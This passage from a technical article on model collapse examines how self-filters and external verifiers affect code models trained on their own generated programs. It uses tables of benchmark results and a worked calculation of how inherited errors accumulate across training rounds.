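- **Perplexity (self)** keeps the programs that the model finds most predictable.
- **Self-score (self)** compares how likely the model is to call a program "good" or "bad", and keeps the top quarter.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, before training and after five rounds. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of Python problems with tests that check the answers.

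| Model and test | Start | No filter | Compilation | Quality rules | Perplexity | Self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
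| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

Every model ended far below its starting point with every filter. These scores don't show that external filters work better, although Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires external verification. On HumanEval+, self-scoring gave the best result for three of the four models. On MBPP+, it gave the worst result for two, and using no filter was best for two.

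Some of the differences are also small. SantaCoder's scores of 10.4% and 7.3% on HumanEval+ correspond to 17 and 12 problems out of 164. In another test, the researchers randomly reversed some of an external filter's decisions. After five rounds, the model kept 23% of its original HumanEval score when no decisions were reversed, 4% when 5% of them were, and 26% when 20% were. It is hard to see why a less reliable filter would help, so chance probably plays a large part in these results.

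The stronger argument for external filters comes from theory. A filter changes how often each program appears in the training data:

share after filtering = share before × chance of acceptance / average chance of acceptance

If every program has the same chance of acceptance, the last two terms cancel and the filter has no effect. A self-filter can drift toward this point because the judge changes with the generator and may start to give higher scores to whatever the generator now writes. A syntax rule, by contrast, stays the same however bad the programs become.

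Song and colleagues report that the self-score filter's acceptance scores rose while the correctness of the model's code fell, which they call a rubber stamp. They give no figures for the rise, and the filter was designed to keep a quarter of the programs in every round, so the share it kept could not rise. With the perplexity filter, the share of SantaCoder's programs that passed rose from 16.7% in the first round to 23.5% in the fifth, while accuracy on MBPP+ fell from 14.3% to 3.2%. The share rose by a similar amount for Qwen2.5-Coder, but its accuracy also rose, from 4.5% to 10.1%. The rubber stamp is therefore a plausible danger, but the evidence for it is mixed so far.

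The external filters had a different weakness. They tested the form of a program more than its correctness. The researchers ran 500 programs from each of several rounds. With the compilation filter, about 88% passed a lenient test in the first round and 89% in the tenth. Without a filter, the share fell from 55% to 35% in five rounds. But the lenient test also passed programs that stopped because a software library was missing. With the compilation filter, only about 12% of programs ran without any error, and those could still give the wrong answer.

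A filter that ran each program and tested its output would better show how well external verification works. Song and colleagues leave this, and larger models, to future work. The models in their study also trained on small sets of programs that the models themselves had generated. Without a filter, about four-fifths of SantaCoder's total drop in HumanEval+ score came in the first round, so such narrow fine-tuning may have caused some of the decline even without repetition.

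### How inherited errors add up

A verifier may catch most new errors and still miss those that the model inherited. The invented calculation below shows the difference this makes, and is valid only while error rates are small. Suppose that in each round, the model makes new errors in 5% of records and also repeats every error in its training data. The verifier catches 80% of the new errors and a share c of the inherited ones:

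next error rate = 0.2 × 5% + (1 − c) × current error rate

The first term is always one percentage point. If c is above zero, the error rate settles at 1% / c.

| Inherited errors caught | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.24% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 40% | 1% | 1.6% | 1.96% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 10% | keeps rising |

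If the verifier catches inherited errors as well as new ones, the error rate barely rises after the first round. If it shares the inherited errors and catches none of them, the rate rises by one point each round. All four cases look the same in the first round, so a team can't distinguish a safe verifier from an unsafe one by testing a single round. The team can estimate c by planting errors that auditors found in earlier releases.

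The assumption that the model repeats every inherited error fits consistent mistakes better than random ones. If the model repeated only half of its inherited errors, the error rate would settle at 2% even if the verifier caught no errors.

### What keeps a verifier independent

For c to stay high, the verifier needs evidence from outside the data where the model learned the error. A new experiment provides this most directly. If a laboratory measures a crystal again, the result doesn't depend on how software read the old paper. Experiments are too slow and expensive for millions of records, but a team could measure a few randomly chosen materials before each release.

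Physical laws also stay the same from round to round, and software can check data against them with little computation, but these checks catch only errors that violate the laws. For computer code, running a program on test cases gives evidence about its behaviour that doesn't depend on a model's assessment. The evidence is less independent if the same model wrote both the program and the tests, because one misunderstanding of the task can make both wrong in the same way.

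Fresh human data can restore facts and rare cases the model has lost. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) notes that one earlier proof of stable training required a large enough share of real data and a starting model already close to the truth. Developers also have trouble telling which data are fresh and human, because generated text still can't be detected reliably. A page copied from a chatbot may look like independent confirmation of the chatbot's mistake.

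A different model is the easiest verifier to obtain, but models often make the same errors, and the news experiment showed that a stronger model can still be a poor filter. Checking answers also does nothing about questions that the generator never produces. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a strong outside model to check answers, while the model in training supplied the questions. After training on the accumulated data, Llama-3-8B improved at some kinds of arithmetic problem it was already good at, such as those about money, and got worse at some it was weaker at, such as algebra and scheduling.

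Luo and colleagues then generated questions aimed at each model's weaknesses and kept those to which the model gave several plausible but different answers. For one Qwen model, this raised the average score on four tests from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.5% for a standard method of generating questions. The gain is small, but every method used the same verifier, so it came from changing what the verifier had to check.

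A verifier can be independent of the generator and still be wrong. A verifier that never changes can't drift along with the model, but by the theorem from Yi and colleagues, the model may end up with the verifier's errors. A second verifier helps most if its errors are in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, where the true average was 10, the first verifier accepted values from 8 to 16 and moved the estimate to 12. If a second verifier accepted values from 4 to 12, only values from 8 to 12 would pass both, and the estimate would stay at 10. If the second verifier had learned from the same sources as the first and also accepted 8 to 16, the estimate would still end at 12.
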